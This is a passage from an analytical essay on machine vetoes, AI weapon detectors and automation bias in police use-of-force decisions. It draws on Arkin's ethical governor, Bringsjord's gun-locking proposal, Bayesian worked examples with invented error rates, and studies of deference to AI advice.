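A machine with final authority can start using force on its own. A supervisor with a stop button can interrupt it only while the communication link works, so a cautious designer would make the machine cease fire when it loses contact. This protects the man in the driveway from a machine that nobody can correct, but it leaves the neighbour unprotected if the man really is about to shoot.

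Isaacs and colleagues describe police robots that patrol without supervision, but the American cases of robot force they list were rare, and people gave the orders. In Dallas in 2016, police used a remote-controlled robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman after negotiations failed. The robot kept officers at a distance but had no authority over the decision. For robots that do have some authority, *Proposed Rules to Determine the Legal Use of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Platforms* (Sinclair, 2018) proposes that the more autonomous a robot is, the less lethal power it should have.

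### The ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed an early machine veto on lethal force, which he called an ethical governor. He and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built it for military robots and wanted it to force a second opinion before a robot fired. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), a survey of such programs, notes that Arkin's team generally gets credit for the first.

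The governor is a separate module between the robot's control program and its weapons. When the control program proposes an attack, the governor first checks whether the target has been identified with enough certainty. It then blocks the attack if it would break a prohibition, such as the ban on attacking hospitals. Next, it blocks the attack unless the mission's rules oblige the robot to make it. Arkin describes the prohibition and obligation checks in Communications of the ACM. If the attack passes both, the governor compares weapons and firing positions to limit harm to civilians, and blocks the attack if none is acceptable.

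Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated drone whose control program proposed attacking every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers were attending a funeral inside an approved target area. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as protected cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor allowed a bomb at a position that spared both buildings, although the people in the taxi might die.

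These tests show that a program can apply written rules in the right order. The team assumed that the robot could identify its targets, so the tests didn't examine whether the program can tell a soldier from a mourner. The governor also relies largely on the robot's own sensors, so it isn't an independent check on their readings.

A police version would need a different test of obligation. A soldier's orders may require an attack, but police law mostly permits force and rarely requires it. The designer could instead test whether lethal force is strictly unavoidable to protect life, which is the standard in the UN principles.

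A governor that could lock an officer's gun would also have to restrain a person. Shim and Arkin later adapted the governor to monitor people, according to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*. Their version follows conversations between caregivers and patients with Parkinson's disease. These patients often lose control of their facial muscles, so caregivers miss cues. Locking a gun is a very different task, because the program would have to act within a second against the wishes of a frightened officer.

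### Guns that refuse to fire

Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, propose that kind of lock for both police and civilian guns. They imagine a version of the El Paso shooting in which an AI locks the attacker's rifle while he is in the car park. If he then attacks people with a knife, the police can shoot him, because the AI controlling their guns classifies the shot as permissible.

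Their program works by logical proof. Its basic rule has this form:

*Φ → O(a, ¬α)*

The person holding the gun ought not to fire if the shot would leave an innocent person unable to pursue any future goals. In that case, the gun locks unless the program can prove an exception.

The exception is the doctrine of double effect, an old principle about acts that have both good and bad results. Bringsjord and colleagues allow a harmful act if it meets these conditions:

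- The act isn't forbidden in itself.
- The good outweighs the harm by more than a set amount.
- The person intends only the good effects.
- The harm isn't the means of achieving the good.
- The person would rather not have to act at all.

In one simulation, the program proved in less than a second that an attacker's gun must lock. In another, where a police shot would kill the attacker and save four officers, the program took 3 seconds to prove that the gun must not lock. Both simulations ran on an ordinary laptop.

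The slower result is a serious problem for police. Officers in the Spokane simulator took a little over a second on average to shoot an armed suspect. If a police gun stayed locked until the program finished its proof, the officer would often be too late. A faster computer might solve this, but those times cover only the proof, and a real system would also have to recognise the people and objects in front of it.

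An AI with a veto would also have to know what the officer intends. Bringsjord and colleagues list knowledge of a person's intentions as a requirement for any AI that guards weapons. A camera that shows the man in the driveway raising a pistol can't show whether the officer wants to stop him or punish him. A veto based on objective reasonableness would avoid much of this difficulty, because the test is what a reasonable officer could do on the same facts. Bringsjord and colleagues say their methods could be used to enforce only the law, although they would prefer machines that follow ethics where local law falls short.

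The condition about means and ends is also hard to apply. If the officer saves the neighbour by killing the man, the man's death seems to be the means. The usual answer is that the officer intends to stop the man and foresees his death without intending it. The program would have to treat stopping him and killing him as separate effects, even when a single bullet does both.

Bringsjord and colleagues answer two practical objections. The first is that some manufacturers will go on making guns without AI. The researchers suggest that AI elsewhere, connected to sensors across a city, could intervene before an attacker arrives. The second is that hackers might strip the AI out of a gun. The researchers suggest building the controls into hardware that nobody can alter, though they concede that this needs more discussion. In a police gun, such controls would also prevent an officer from overriding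 the AI when it is wrong, unless the designer provides a way to do so.

### Power to restrain but not to start

The argument for giving a machine only a veto is that every shot still requires a person to choose to fire. If the machine mistakes a phone for a pistol, it leaves the officer's gun unlocked but doesn't fire it. A decision to hold fire is also usually easier to reverse than a shot.

But a machine that can only veto force can still cause a death if its veto is wrong. Suppose the man in the driveway turns and aims a real pistol at the neighbour, and the machine misclassifies the pistol as a phone because of glare. The officer pulls the trigger, the gun stays locked, and the neighbour dies.

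One reply is to let the officer override the machine, as Arkin's design allows. In Communications of the ACM, he describes a negative override, "like a big red button" for stopping the robot, and a positive override for when the robot does not fire and the operator insists that it should. A police gun could have an override switch on the grip, or fire on a second, harder pull of the trigger.

An override helps when the officer is right and the machine is wrong, if it is quick. Adding a second would nearly double the time that officers in Spokane took to fire. An override also weakens the veto in the cases that matter most, because an officer who is certain that a phone is a gun will override the machine as confidently as one who is right. The veto would then mainly stop officers who are already unsure, and a spoken warning might do that without the risk of a locked gun.

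The case for a veto is stronger when the officer's own life doesn't depend on the weapon. Isaacs and colleagues note that a robot lets police hold fire in ambiguous situations because the operator is safe. A wrong veto on the robot's weapon may still lead to a hostage's death, but it won't leave the operator facing a gunman and unable to fire. A veto on an officer's pistol makes most sense when it is based on a simple fact that the machine can detect more reliably than the officer, such as a colleague standing in the line of fire.

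Even a good veto could encourage some shots. If officers learn that the gun locks when a shot is wrong, they may take an unlocked gun as approval, even though it may be unlocked only because the machine had no view of the person's hands or no rule that covered the situation.

### Formal and actual authority

A person has formal authority if the rules give them the right to decide, and actual authority if they can change the outcome in practice. An officer may have formal authority over a recommendation but lack the time to assess it or the permission to reject it, and in either case the recommendation functions as a decision.

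Hawley and colleagues describe how automation turned operators of air defence missile systems into supervisors, who risk losing track of the situation and getting out of practice. In both Gulf wars, the US Army's Patriot system shot down ballistic missiles in automatic mode while operators monitored it. Despite this monitoring, it also attacked friendly forces unacceptably often, which Hawley and colleagues attribute to the system misclassifying what it was tracking.

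Keeping a person in charge of the last step may help. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control with two degrees of automation. When the computer found and identified the target but pilots controlled weapon release, they responded faster on a monitoring task than under full automation. The study recommends leaving release to the pilot. But a faster response doesn't mean the pilot would notice a wrong target, especially if the computer has already identified it as hostile.

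Time is the harder limit in policing. If a machine gives an officer one second to object before it fires, the officer will rarely manage to do so. This may count as human control under the rules, but the machine would make the decision in most such cases.

Officers' freedom to ignore the AI's advice can also disappear gradually. Sampson asks whether police AI is "a decision-making tool or a decision support tool", and whether a force that has spent public money on it has a duty to get the most out of it. Under pressure to make full use of the software, a chief might first tell officers to consider its advice and later discipline those who ignore it, even if the software hasn't changed.

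Authority can also shift from the machine to the officer. If officers override every veto out of habit, the machine's veto has no practical effect. To find out who really decides, a department would have to look at cases in which the officer and the machine disagreed, and check whether the officer had time to judge the scene.

Whoever sets an AI system's certainty threshold makes part of the officer's decision months in advance, away from the scene. In Arkin's design, people set the required certainty about a target before the mission begins. Someone would have to do the same for a police gun unlocked by a machine. A gun that unlocks at 60 percent certainty that a weapon is present would allow shots that a 90 percent threshold would block.

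## What a second judgement adds: error rates and worked numbers

How far an officer should trust a machine's warning depends on how often each is wrong and on how rare real threats are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that officers have 1,000 encounters with people who might be dangerous. Twenty pose a real threat and 980 are harmless. The officers detect 90 percent of the threats, and a machine detects 95 percent. Each also mistakes 5 percent of the harmless people for threats. Such a false alarm could lead to a shot, a drawn pistol or only a step back.

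### Bayes' rule and rare threats

The machine warns about 19 of the 20 real threats. It also warns about 49 of the 980 harmless people. So 19 of its 68 warnings are correct, which gives them a positive predictive value (the share of threat warnings that turn out to be correct) of about 28 percent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

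*P(threat | warning) = P(warning | threat) × P(threat) / P(warning)*

*= (0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.28*

The upright bar means "given". The machine catches 95 percent of threats, but only 28 percent of its warnings are right, because harmless people outnumber dangerous ones by 49 to 1. Of the 932 encounters in which it gives no warning, only one involves a threat.

The share of encounters that involve a threat, here 2 percent, is the base rate, and the reliability of a warning depends on it. The same machine's warnings would be correct less than 2 percent of the time if one encounter in 1,000 involved a threat, and 95 percent of the time if half did. A department that runs the machine at every traffic stop will therefore get much less reliable warnings than one that uses it only on calls about armed people.

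Weapon scanners in schools have this problem. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that students in 27 Baltimore city high schools walk through Evolv scanners 14,000 times each morning. About 30 percent of these entries, or roughly 4,200 a day, trigger an alert, nearly all for things like laptops and drink containers. School officials said the scanners had found no weapons in the previous school year. Walk-through scanners work differently from cameras, but any detector with a high false-alarm rate will produce mostly wrong alerts where weapons are rare.

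An officer could also mistake a machine's confidence score for the chance that its warning is correct. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes a lawsuit over Omnilert, a program that looks for guns in school camera footage. The suit alleges that the program gave a 90 percent probability that a gun was present when a student was holding a bag of crisps. One such error is little evidence that the program's scores are too high, since warnings accurately scored at 90 percent are still wrong one time in ten. But a program that learns from pictures in which guns are common will tend to give scores that are too high in places where guns are rare.

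### When the officer and the machine agree

Odds make it easier to combine two judgements. Before anyone judges, the odds of a threat are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The machine is 19 times as likely to warn about a threat as about a harmless person (0.95 / 0.05), so its warning multiplies the odds by 19. The officer's judgement that someone is a threat multiplies them by 18 (0.90 / 0.05). If the two judgements are independent, both multiplications apply:

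*(1 / 49) × 18 × 19 ≈ 7*

Odds of 7 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 87 percent. Counting encounters gives the same result. The officer and the machine both recognise 17.1 of the 20 threats, and both raise a false alarm about 2.45 of the harmless people. (The fractions are averages over many sets of 1,000 encounters.)

Disagreement is informative too. If the officer sees a threat but the machine does not flag one, the machine's result divides the odds of a threat by 19. This almost cancels the effect of the officer's judgement and returns the probability to about 2 percent, roughly what it was before either assessment. If only the machine flags a threat, the probability is about 4 percent. An officer who trusted these numbers would be far less ready to fire after learning that the machine had not flagged a threat.

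A department could use the two judgements in several ways. If officers act on their own judgement alone, there are 49 false alarms and 2 misses. If they act only when both judgements indicate a threat, as under dual consent or a machine veto, false alarms fall to about 2.5, but misses rise to 2.9 because the machine misses some threats that the officer recognises. If they act when either judgement indicates a threat, misses fall to 0.1, but false alarms rise to about 96.

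Both rules reduce one kind of error but increase the other. Requiring agreement prevents about 52 false alarms for each extra miss, while acting on either warning adds about 24 false alarms for each miss it prevents. On these figures, requiring agreement is attractive to anyone who considers a miss less than about 52 times as bad as a false alarm, but this conclusion depends heavily on the two judgements being independent.

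### When they make the same mistake

The two judgements are independent only if the machine is no more likely to err in encounters that fool the officer than in any others. If it instead errs in half the cases where the officer raises a false alarm, it still raises 49 false alarms in total, but 24.5 of them now coincide with the officer's. Requiring agreement then leaves 24.5 false alarms, ten times as many as before. The predictive value of agreement falls from 87 percent to about 41 percent (17.1 out of 41.6), so when both see a threat, they are more likely to be wrong than right.

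This much overlap can arise without the machine copying the officer. Suppose that 98 of the 980 harmless encounters are confusing, that the officer and the machine each have an independent 50 percent chance of error in these, and that neither errs in the rest. On average, each then raises 49 false alarms, and both are wrong in a quarter of the confusing encounters, or 24.5.

Some conditions can make an encounter hard to interpret for both the officer and the machine. Darkness hides a hand from the eye and from an ordinary camera. A body camera on the officer's chest has nearly the same view as the officer, so a car door can block both views. If the officer and the machine rely on the same drone video, a blurred frame affects them equally.

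A harmless object can also look like a gun because of how someone holds it. The Baltimore Banner reports that Maryland's education inspector general investigated the alert over the bag of crisps and attributed it to the position and angle of the student's hand. The bag stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, near his hip. An officer might well have misread the same posture. *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, by Jacobs, describes another case, in which a ZeroEyes program mistook a student's clarinet for a gun. ZeroEyes has human analysts check such images before it notifies a school, and they apparently failed to catch the mistake.

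Misses can coincide as well. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) describes a shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025. Omnilert was running, but the gunman did not show his pistol in view of the cameras it monitored. A person watching those cameras would have missed it too. In the invented example, suppose the one threat the machine misses is also one of the two the officer misses. Acting on either warning would then leave one miss rather than 0.1.

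A camera with a different view, such as a drone on the other side of the suspect, may therefore add more than a better program analysing the same picture.

### When they disagree

The effect of advice depends on what the officer does when the machine disagrees. Suppose officers adopt the machine's view in 60 percent of disagreements, whichever way it points. They drop about 28 of their own false alarms and take on about 28 of the machine's, so they still make 49. The general formula, in which *d* is the share of disagreements where the officer gives way, is:

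*errors = (1 − d) × officer's errors + d × machine's errors*

The officer and the machine each raise 49 false alarms, so the result is 49 for every value of *d*, whether or not their errors overlap. Misses fall from 2 to 1.4 because the machine detects more threats than the officer does.

Officers who defer to the machine at a fixed rate can therefore never do better than the more accurate of the two on either kind of error. They do better only if they are more likely to change their minds when the machine is right than when it is wrong. For example, if they took another look whenever the machine disagreed and decided correctly 80 percent of the time, false alarms would fall to about 21 and misses to about 0.7.

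The table compares the rules. It shows false alarms both when errors are independent and when half of the false alarms coincide. Misses are independent in both cases.

| Rule | False alarms, independent | False alarms, half shared | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | 49 | 49 | 2.0 |
| Machine alone | 49 | 49 | 1.0 |
| Act only if both see a threat | 2.5 | 24.5 | 2.9 |
| Act if either sees a threat | 95.6 | 73.5 | 0.1 |
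| Officer gives way in 60% of disagreements | 49 | 49 | 1.4 |
| Officer looks again at disagreements, 80% right | 21.1 | 34.3 | 0.7 |

The second look is the only one of these rules that produces fewer errors of both kinds than either the officer or the machine alone. It helps less when the officer and the machine raise the same false alarms, because nothing then prompts the officer to look again. The 80 percent is also an optimistic assumption for an officer who has only a second to spare.

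### How likely a threat must be

Choosing between these rules requires a judgement about how bad each error is. Let *p* be the probability that a person is a threat, *F* the cost of acting against a harmless person, and *M* the cost of failing to act against a real threat. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and holding back has an expected cost of *pM*. Acting is therefore the less costly choice when:

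*p > F / (F + M)*

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. It falls to 25 percent if a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, and rises to 90 percent if a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss.

If using force wrongly is as bad as wrongly holding back, an officer should act only when the threat is more likely real than not. The chance that it is real is 28 percent after the machine's warning alone, which is too low, and 87 percent when two independent judgements agree, which is enough. But if half the false alarms coincide, the chance is only 41 percent even when both judgements agree. So whether agreement is enough to justify force can depend on how much the errors overlap, which a department can't learn from the two separate accuracy rates.

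The threshold also depends on the action. Moving behind a car does very little harm to a harmless person, so a 28 percent chance of a threat may easily justify it. Shooting a harmless person may kill them, so the same 28 percent would justify a shot only if failing to shoot a real threat were at least 2.6 times as bad as shooting a harmless person. Passing the threshold does not make a shot lawful, since the legal test is not a formula.

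### Who sets the costs

Someone decides how serious each kind of error is, even if nobody writes the decision down. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes a weapon detector that misses some weapons but makes few false detections. It calls this balance favourable because limiting false alarms matters in surveillance. That is a reasonable engineering choice, but it is also a judgement about how serious a missed weapon is compared with a false alarm. Police who bought such a detector and kept its settings would adopt that judgement too.

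Officers and the public may weigh the errors differently, because an officer can die from a miss and a harmless suspect from a false alarm. One argument for equal weights is that both errors can kill an innocent person. A gunman may kill several people, which favours a heavier weight on misses. Two points favour a heavier weight on false alarms: a false alarm can make the state the killer, and a miss doesn't always end in a death, because the officer may be behind cover or the attack may fail. Reasonable people will choose different weights, and an elected or independent oversight body would be better placed to settle them than a vendor or a frightened officer. It could publish its choice before the machine goes into use.

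### What delay costs

The table treats every judgement as instant. Suppose officers must wait for the machine to agree before they fire, and one real attacker in ten strikes during the wait. That adds 1.7 misses, for a total of 4.6, more than twice as many as officers make alone.

Current systems are slow compared with how quickly officers shoot. According to Undark, ZeroEyes is said to need less than five seconds to capture an image, have a person check it and dispatch police. That is fast for a school but several times longer than officers in the Spokane simulator took to shoot. The detector in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* checks several frames before it confirms a weapon, which reduces false detections but takes time.

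Waiting can still be the best choice when the evidence is doubtful. Take the case in which both judgements agree but the probability of a threat is only 41 percent, and count each error as a cost of 1. Firing has an expected cost of 0.59 and holding back 0.41. Suppose another look supplies fresh evidence and gives the right answer 80 percent of the time. If *r* is the chance that a real attacker strikes during that look, waiting costs:

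*0.20 + 0.33r*

Waiting is then better than deciding at once if *r* is below about 64 percent. But at a probability of 87 percent, the expected loss from firing is only 0.13, and the look isn't worth taking even if it carries no danger. Cover lowers *r*, so an officer behind it can wait more often.

### Measured accuracy

The published figures closest to the invented machine's rates come from fixed cameras. In *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Videos*, Das, Amini and Wu (2025) trained a program to sort video clips by whether they contained a gun. On staged footage, several versions made no errors. On real security-camera footage of shootings and other scenes, the best version classified 92 percent of clips correctly. It flagged 96 percent of the clips that contained a gun, and 89 percent of the clips it flagged contained one.

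Those percentages fit a test of about 50 clips with three false alarms, or a false-alarm rate of about 12 percent. With so few clips, the true rate could easily be half or double that. Das and colleagues found that the program sometimes mistook similar handheld objects for guns, and they expect it to do worse in poor light or bad weather.

If the invented machine had these rates, only about 14 percent of its warnings would be correct. The effect of deference would change too. Officers who deferred to the machine in 60 percent of disagreements would raise about 90 false alarms instead of 49, while their misses would fall from 2 to about 1.3. Following the machine more often would then seriously harm people who posed no threat.

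Reported precision, the share of detections that are correct, can make a detector look better than it would be on patrol. The detector in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* had a precision of 94.3 percent and found 90.2 percent of the weapons in 2,191 test images. About 80 percent of those images contained a weapon. With threats that common, the invented machine's precision would be nearly 99 percent, but it is only 28 percent when 2 percent of people are threats.

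Body-camera footage is harder to analyse because it is shaky and often dark or blurred. *EgoPolice* (Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on real police recordings and found that even the best struggled to recognise a drawn weapon. The test covered 12 models and 185 hours of footage, according to Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage*. The best models correctly identified what was happening in one-minute clips about 77 percent of the time, and the worst 11 percent. Newer models have since replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 4.1, two of the models tested, so the best current result may be higher.

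Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, tested newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 27 British body-camera recordings totalling 118 minutes. Their best system scored 63.1 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines the share of events found with the share of reported events that were correct. The recordings did not support 13.6 percent of the events it reported. They over-represent serious incidents, and many came from news outlets that had edited them, so they are a poor sample of ordinary patrol.

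Both studies tested software for reviewing recordings, and the events they describe are mostly police actions, such as handcuffing someone or drawing a weapon. A score for recognising those actions doesn't measure how often a machine would mistake a civilian's phone for a gun. The body-camera results give reason to doubt the invented machine's figures of 95 and 5 percent, but they don't supply replacements.

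Field records from schools are also hard to convert into error rates. Matthews reports that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 percent of the objects its software flagged in Baltimore County schools. Fewer than 1 percent of the remaining alerts required police. The lawsuit treats this as a false-positive rate above 99 percent, but some alerts involved replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look.

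Even if all those alerts had been wrong, the false-alarm rate per student could still be tiny. The monitoring costs Matthews gives imply about 110,000 students. A 5 percent rate per student per day would mean about 5,500 alerts a day, but The Baltimore Banner reports only "thousands" sent to staff since 2023. Most students hold nothing that resembles a gun, while police often meet people because somebody has reported a danger, so a low false-alarm rate in a school corridor may not hold at a police stop.

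The criminologist Beidi Dong told Undark that gun-detection algorithms work well scientifically, but that "we don't know yet how successful or valid" they are in the real world. These algorithms detect weapons rather than threats, so a correct report of a lawfully carried pistol counts as a success in their tests.

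## Automation bias in decisions about force

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. It can lead to an error of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation, as when a weapon detector reports a gun and an officer shoots a man holding a phone. It can also lead to an error of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, a detector gives no alert, so an officer walks up to a car and overlooks the pistol on the seat.

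The terms "error of commission" and "error of omission" describe how the machine misled the officer, regardless of whether the officer used too much force or too little. If a machine wrongly reports that a gunman is holding a phone, and the officer therefore holds fire while the gunman takes aim, the officer makes an error of commission, even though the result is a missed threat.

In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) count an error as automation bias only if the person had access to evidence that contradicted the machine. On their view, a pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction is biased if the instruments show a discrepancy, but not if there is no such evidence. They also exclude errors that people make under an unreasonable workload. So if an officer can't see a suspect's hands, or has no time to look, a mistaken shot after a false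 warning may be the fault of the system's design rather than the officer's bias.

### The engine-fire experiments

Much of the early evidence comes from aviation. In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) studied pilots in a simulated engine emergency. An automated checklist wrongly advised shutting down the engine that was not on fire. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75 percent of pilots with this checklist followed the advice even though their instruments contradicted it, while 25 percent of those with a traditional paper checklist made the same error. The 50-point difference is the best measure of the automated advice's effect, because a quarter of pilots made the error without it.

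Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a cockpit display falsely indicated an engine fire. The pilots had been reminded beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but virtually all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. Aviation Today suggests that self-doubt may explain this as well as faith in the computer does, because a pilot who has not followed events closely may assume he has missed something. An officer who arrives late at a standoff could make the same assumption.

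Some of these pilots may also have acted reasonably, because an airliner can usually fly on its remaining engines, while a real fire that the crew ignores could destroy it. But an officer who shoots on a false warning could kill someone needlessly.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots in automated cockpits and found that they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. Taylor's officers likewise never mentioned the dispatcher when they explained their shots. An officer's own account is therefore weak evidence of whether a machine's warning influenced a shooting.

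### Why people defer

One explanation for automation bias is that checking a machine takes attention, and people tend to use as little of it as they can. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs with a simulated support system. In the simpler cases, wrong advice raised errors of omission by 33.3 percent and errors of commission by 65.8 percent, compared with no support. This was partly because students looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

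People may also believe the machine is better than they are. In experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, most participants expected an automated aid to outperform a human one by a wide margin. Explaining why the aid might err increased their trust in it, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had. Klingbeil and colleagues found a similar effect in a game where players decided whether to cooperate with a partner. Among players who thought their partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6 percent cooperated without advice, but 44 percent did when an AI supposedly recommended it. The same advice from a supposed expert had no significant effect.

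Saving effort can't easily explain the players' choices in the game, because they had already assessed their partner before the advice arrived. Jovchevski and colleagues therefore distinguish weak automation bias, in which people don't check the machine, from strong automation bias, in which they follow it despite seeing contrary evidence. An officer warned of a gun shows the weak form by firing without looking at the person's hand, and the strong form by seeing a phone there but trusting the warning anyway.

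How much people defer to a computer because they believe it is superior, rather than to save effort, seems to depend on how hard the evidence is to get. Skitka and colleagues found that belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted compliance when contrary information was in plain view, but only weakly when people had to search for it. An officer on patrol often has to search, for example by moving to see a hidden hand, so saving effort may matter more there than belief in the computer's superiority.

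Divided attention makes checking harder. An officer who is driving, listening to the radio and watching bystanders may leave scanning for guns to an automated detector. But Lyell and Coiera, in a 2017 review, found automation bias even when people had a single task, such as reading a heart trace. Freeing officers from other tasks would probably reduce automation bias without eliminating it.

A person who shares a decision with a machine may also feel less responsible for it. Mosier and colleagues tried to make some of the pilots in their experiment feel more accountable, but this had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors. However, the researchers found this pattern only after the experiment, and careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable. So a police department can't assume that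 officers will check a machine because a rule makes them responsible for the outcome.

People sometimes defer to software to protect themselves. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that software could predict reoffending but preferred to use it because it reduced their professional risk. An officer who thinks an inquiry will excuse a shot that the system's advice supported has a similar motive to defer, even if he or she doubts the advice.

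### Random advice on whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) at the University of California, Merced, ran the most direct test of deference to AI about lethal force in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. They asked participants to imagine controlling an armed drone over 12 destinations. At each one, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which it had carried. They rated their confidence from 0 to 100, heard a robot's opinion and answered again. After one more comment from the robot, they chose whether to fire a missile.

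The robot disagreed with the participant's first answer in half the trials, whatever the right answer was. It introduced itself as fallible and left the decision to the participant, but participants didn't know that its opinions were random. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. They also explained that enemies who escaped would kill civilians, so participants couldn't protect civilians just by refusing to fire.

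The first experiment used 135 undergraduates, and the second used 423 adults in the United States who took part online.

| Measure | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Force decisions reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Identifications kept when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Accuracy of first identifications | 72.1% | 65.0% |
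| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

A reversed force decision is one that contradicts the participant's first identification, such as a decision to fire at people the participant first took for civilians.

These percentages are shares of cases, not people. Each participant faced six disagreements, so a rate of 58.3 percent means an average of about 3.5 reversals per person. That average doesn't show how many people resisted every time. The university's press release mistakenly said that "about two-thirds of people" let a robot change their minds, and much of the press coverage made the same mistake.

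Accuracy fell because participants gave way to the robot so often. When there are only two answers, a robot that disagrees is right only if the participant is wrong, and about 28 percent of first answers in Experiment 1 were wrong. If participants had reversed 58.3 percent of their answers regardless of which were right, their accuracy would have fallen to about 46 percent. Accuracy fell only to 53.8 percent because they gave way more often when their first answer was wrong.

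The same calculation for Experiment 2 gives about 45 percent, but accuracy fell further, to 41.3 percent. This is odd because Holbrook and colleagues found that these participants were also more likely to keep a correct answer than a wrong one. The size of the fall in Experiment 2 is therefore less certain than the fact that accuracy fell.

Confidence strongly affected whether people deferred to the robot. In Experiment 1, people who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had rated their confidence at 66 on average, while those who reversed had rated theirs at 49. After reversing, their average confidence was 48, so they adopted the robot's view without becoming any surer. When the robot agreed with people, their confidence rose by 16 points, although its opinion was random and gave them no new information. An officer who has misjudged a suspect could similarly become more certain if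 a machine happens to make the same mistake.

The robot's body and manner made little difference. A life-size robot in the room had no more influence than one on a screen. In Experiment 2, participants changed 65.1 percent of their identifications when a plain machine disagreed in a text box, compared with 67.9 percent when a talking humanoid disagreed. A short alert in an officer's glasses might therefore influence the officer nearly as much as a lifelike voice would.

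Participants were less willing to change an answer from ally to enemy than from enemy to ally. Holbrook and colleagues infer that people may resist bad advice to harm someone more than bad advice to hold back. In policing, that would mean a false "no gun" misleads officers more than a false "gun". But the participants were in no danger, and fear for one's own life could easily reverse the pattern.

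### From the drone task to the street

Holbrook extends the finding to officers whom AI might influence to use lethal force. The experiments support a general concern, but their rates probably don't apply to police.

The participants had no training in the use of force and could take as long as they liked over each answer. The drone task therefore can't show whether an officer in a hurry would rely on the machine more, because there is no time to check it, or less, because there is no time to take in its output.

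Participants also never learned whether they or the robot had been right. Officers who used a detector every week would discover many of its false alarms, because they would search people and find only phones. They would discover fewer of its misses, since they often have no reason to search someone the machine hasn't flagged. Feedback on patrol might therefore make officers distrust the machine's alarms but continue to trust it when it raises none.

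The drone task differs from police decisions mainly in that it tests memory. Participants could not look at the symbol again once it had vanished, whereas an officer can often look again at a suspect's hand. Under the stricter definition of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues use, it is doubtful that participants with only a faint memory of the symbol were biased at all. The closest police equivalent is an officer who glimpsed an object before the suspect turned away.

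The study also had no human adviser for comparison. People who feel unsure may defer to anyone who seems competent, so the results show that participants trusted a robot too much, but not that they did so because it was a machine.

### When deferring is reasonable

Suppose an officer judges whether an object is a gun and is right with probability *a*, a machine is right with probability *m*, and their errors are independent. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and:

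*P(machine right, given that they disagree) = m(1 − a) / (m(1 − a) + a(1 − m))*

When the machine is right more often than the officer, it is also more likely to be right when they disagree. If the officer is right 55 percent of the time and the machine 80 percent, the officer should expect the machine to be right in about 77 percent of their disagreements. That is a reason to believe the machine about what the object is, but it is not always enough to justify a shot.

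Participants in the drone experiments began with an average confidence of about 55 out of 100. If they took that to mean they were right about 55 percent of the time, it made sense to follow any robot they thought was more accurate. In Experiment 2, they rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9. They had misjudged both, but deferring to the robot was reasonable given what they believed.

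Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have noticed that something was wrong because the robot disagreed with them half the time, but this was a weaker clue than it looks. A person who is right 55 percent of the time should expect to agree with a robot that is right 90 percent of the time in only 54 percent of trials. Nobody could distinguish that from 50 percent over 12 trials. Even someone who knew they were right 72 percent of the time would expect about eight agreements rather than six.

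Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study in which 28 pathology experts made 560 estimates of the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with an AI's help. The experts replaced their own estimate with the AI's in 67 cases, which improved 29 estimates and made 38 worse. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's actual performance warrants, however confident the user feels, so being unsure would not by itself justify the experts' deference.

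Their reply works as a definition, and it is the right one for a department that wants to know whether its officers rely too much on a machine. It doesn't settle whether a particular officer was at fault, which depends on what the officer could have known. Jovchevski and colleagues give a clearer case of their own, in which a loan officer knows that an AI has little data on people with irregular incomes but still follows its low rating of such an applicant. The police equivalent is an officer who knows that a detector performs badly in the dark but still acts on its warning at night without looking again.

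### Experience with AI

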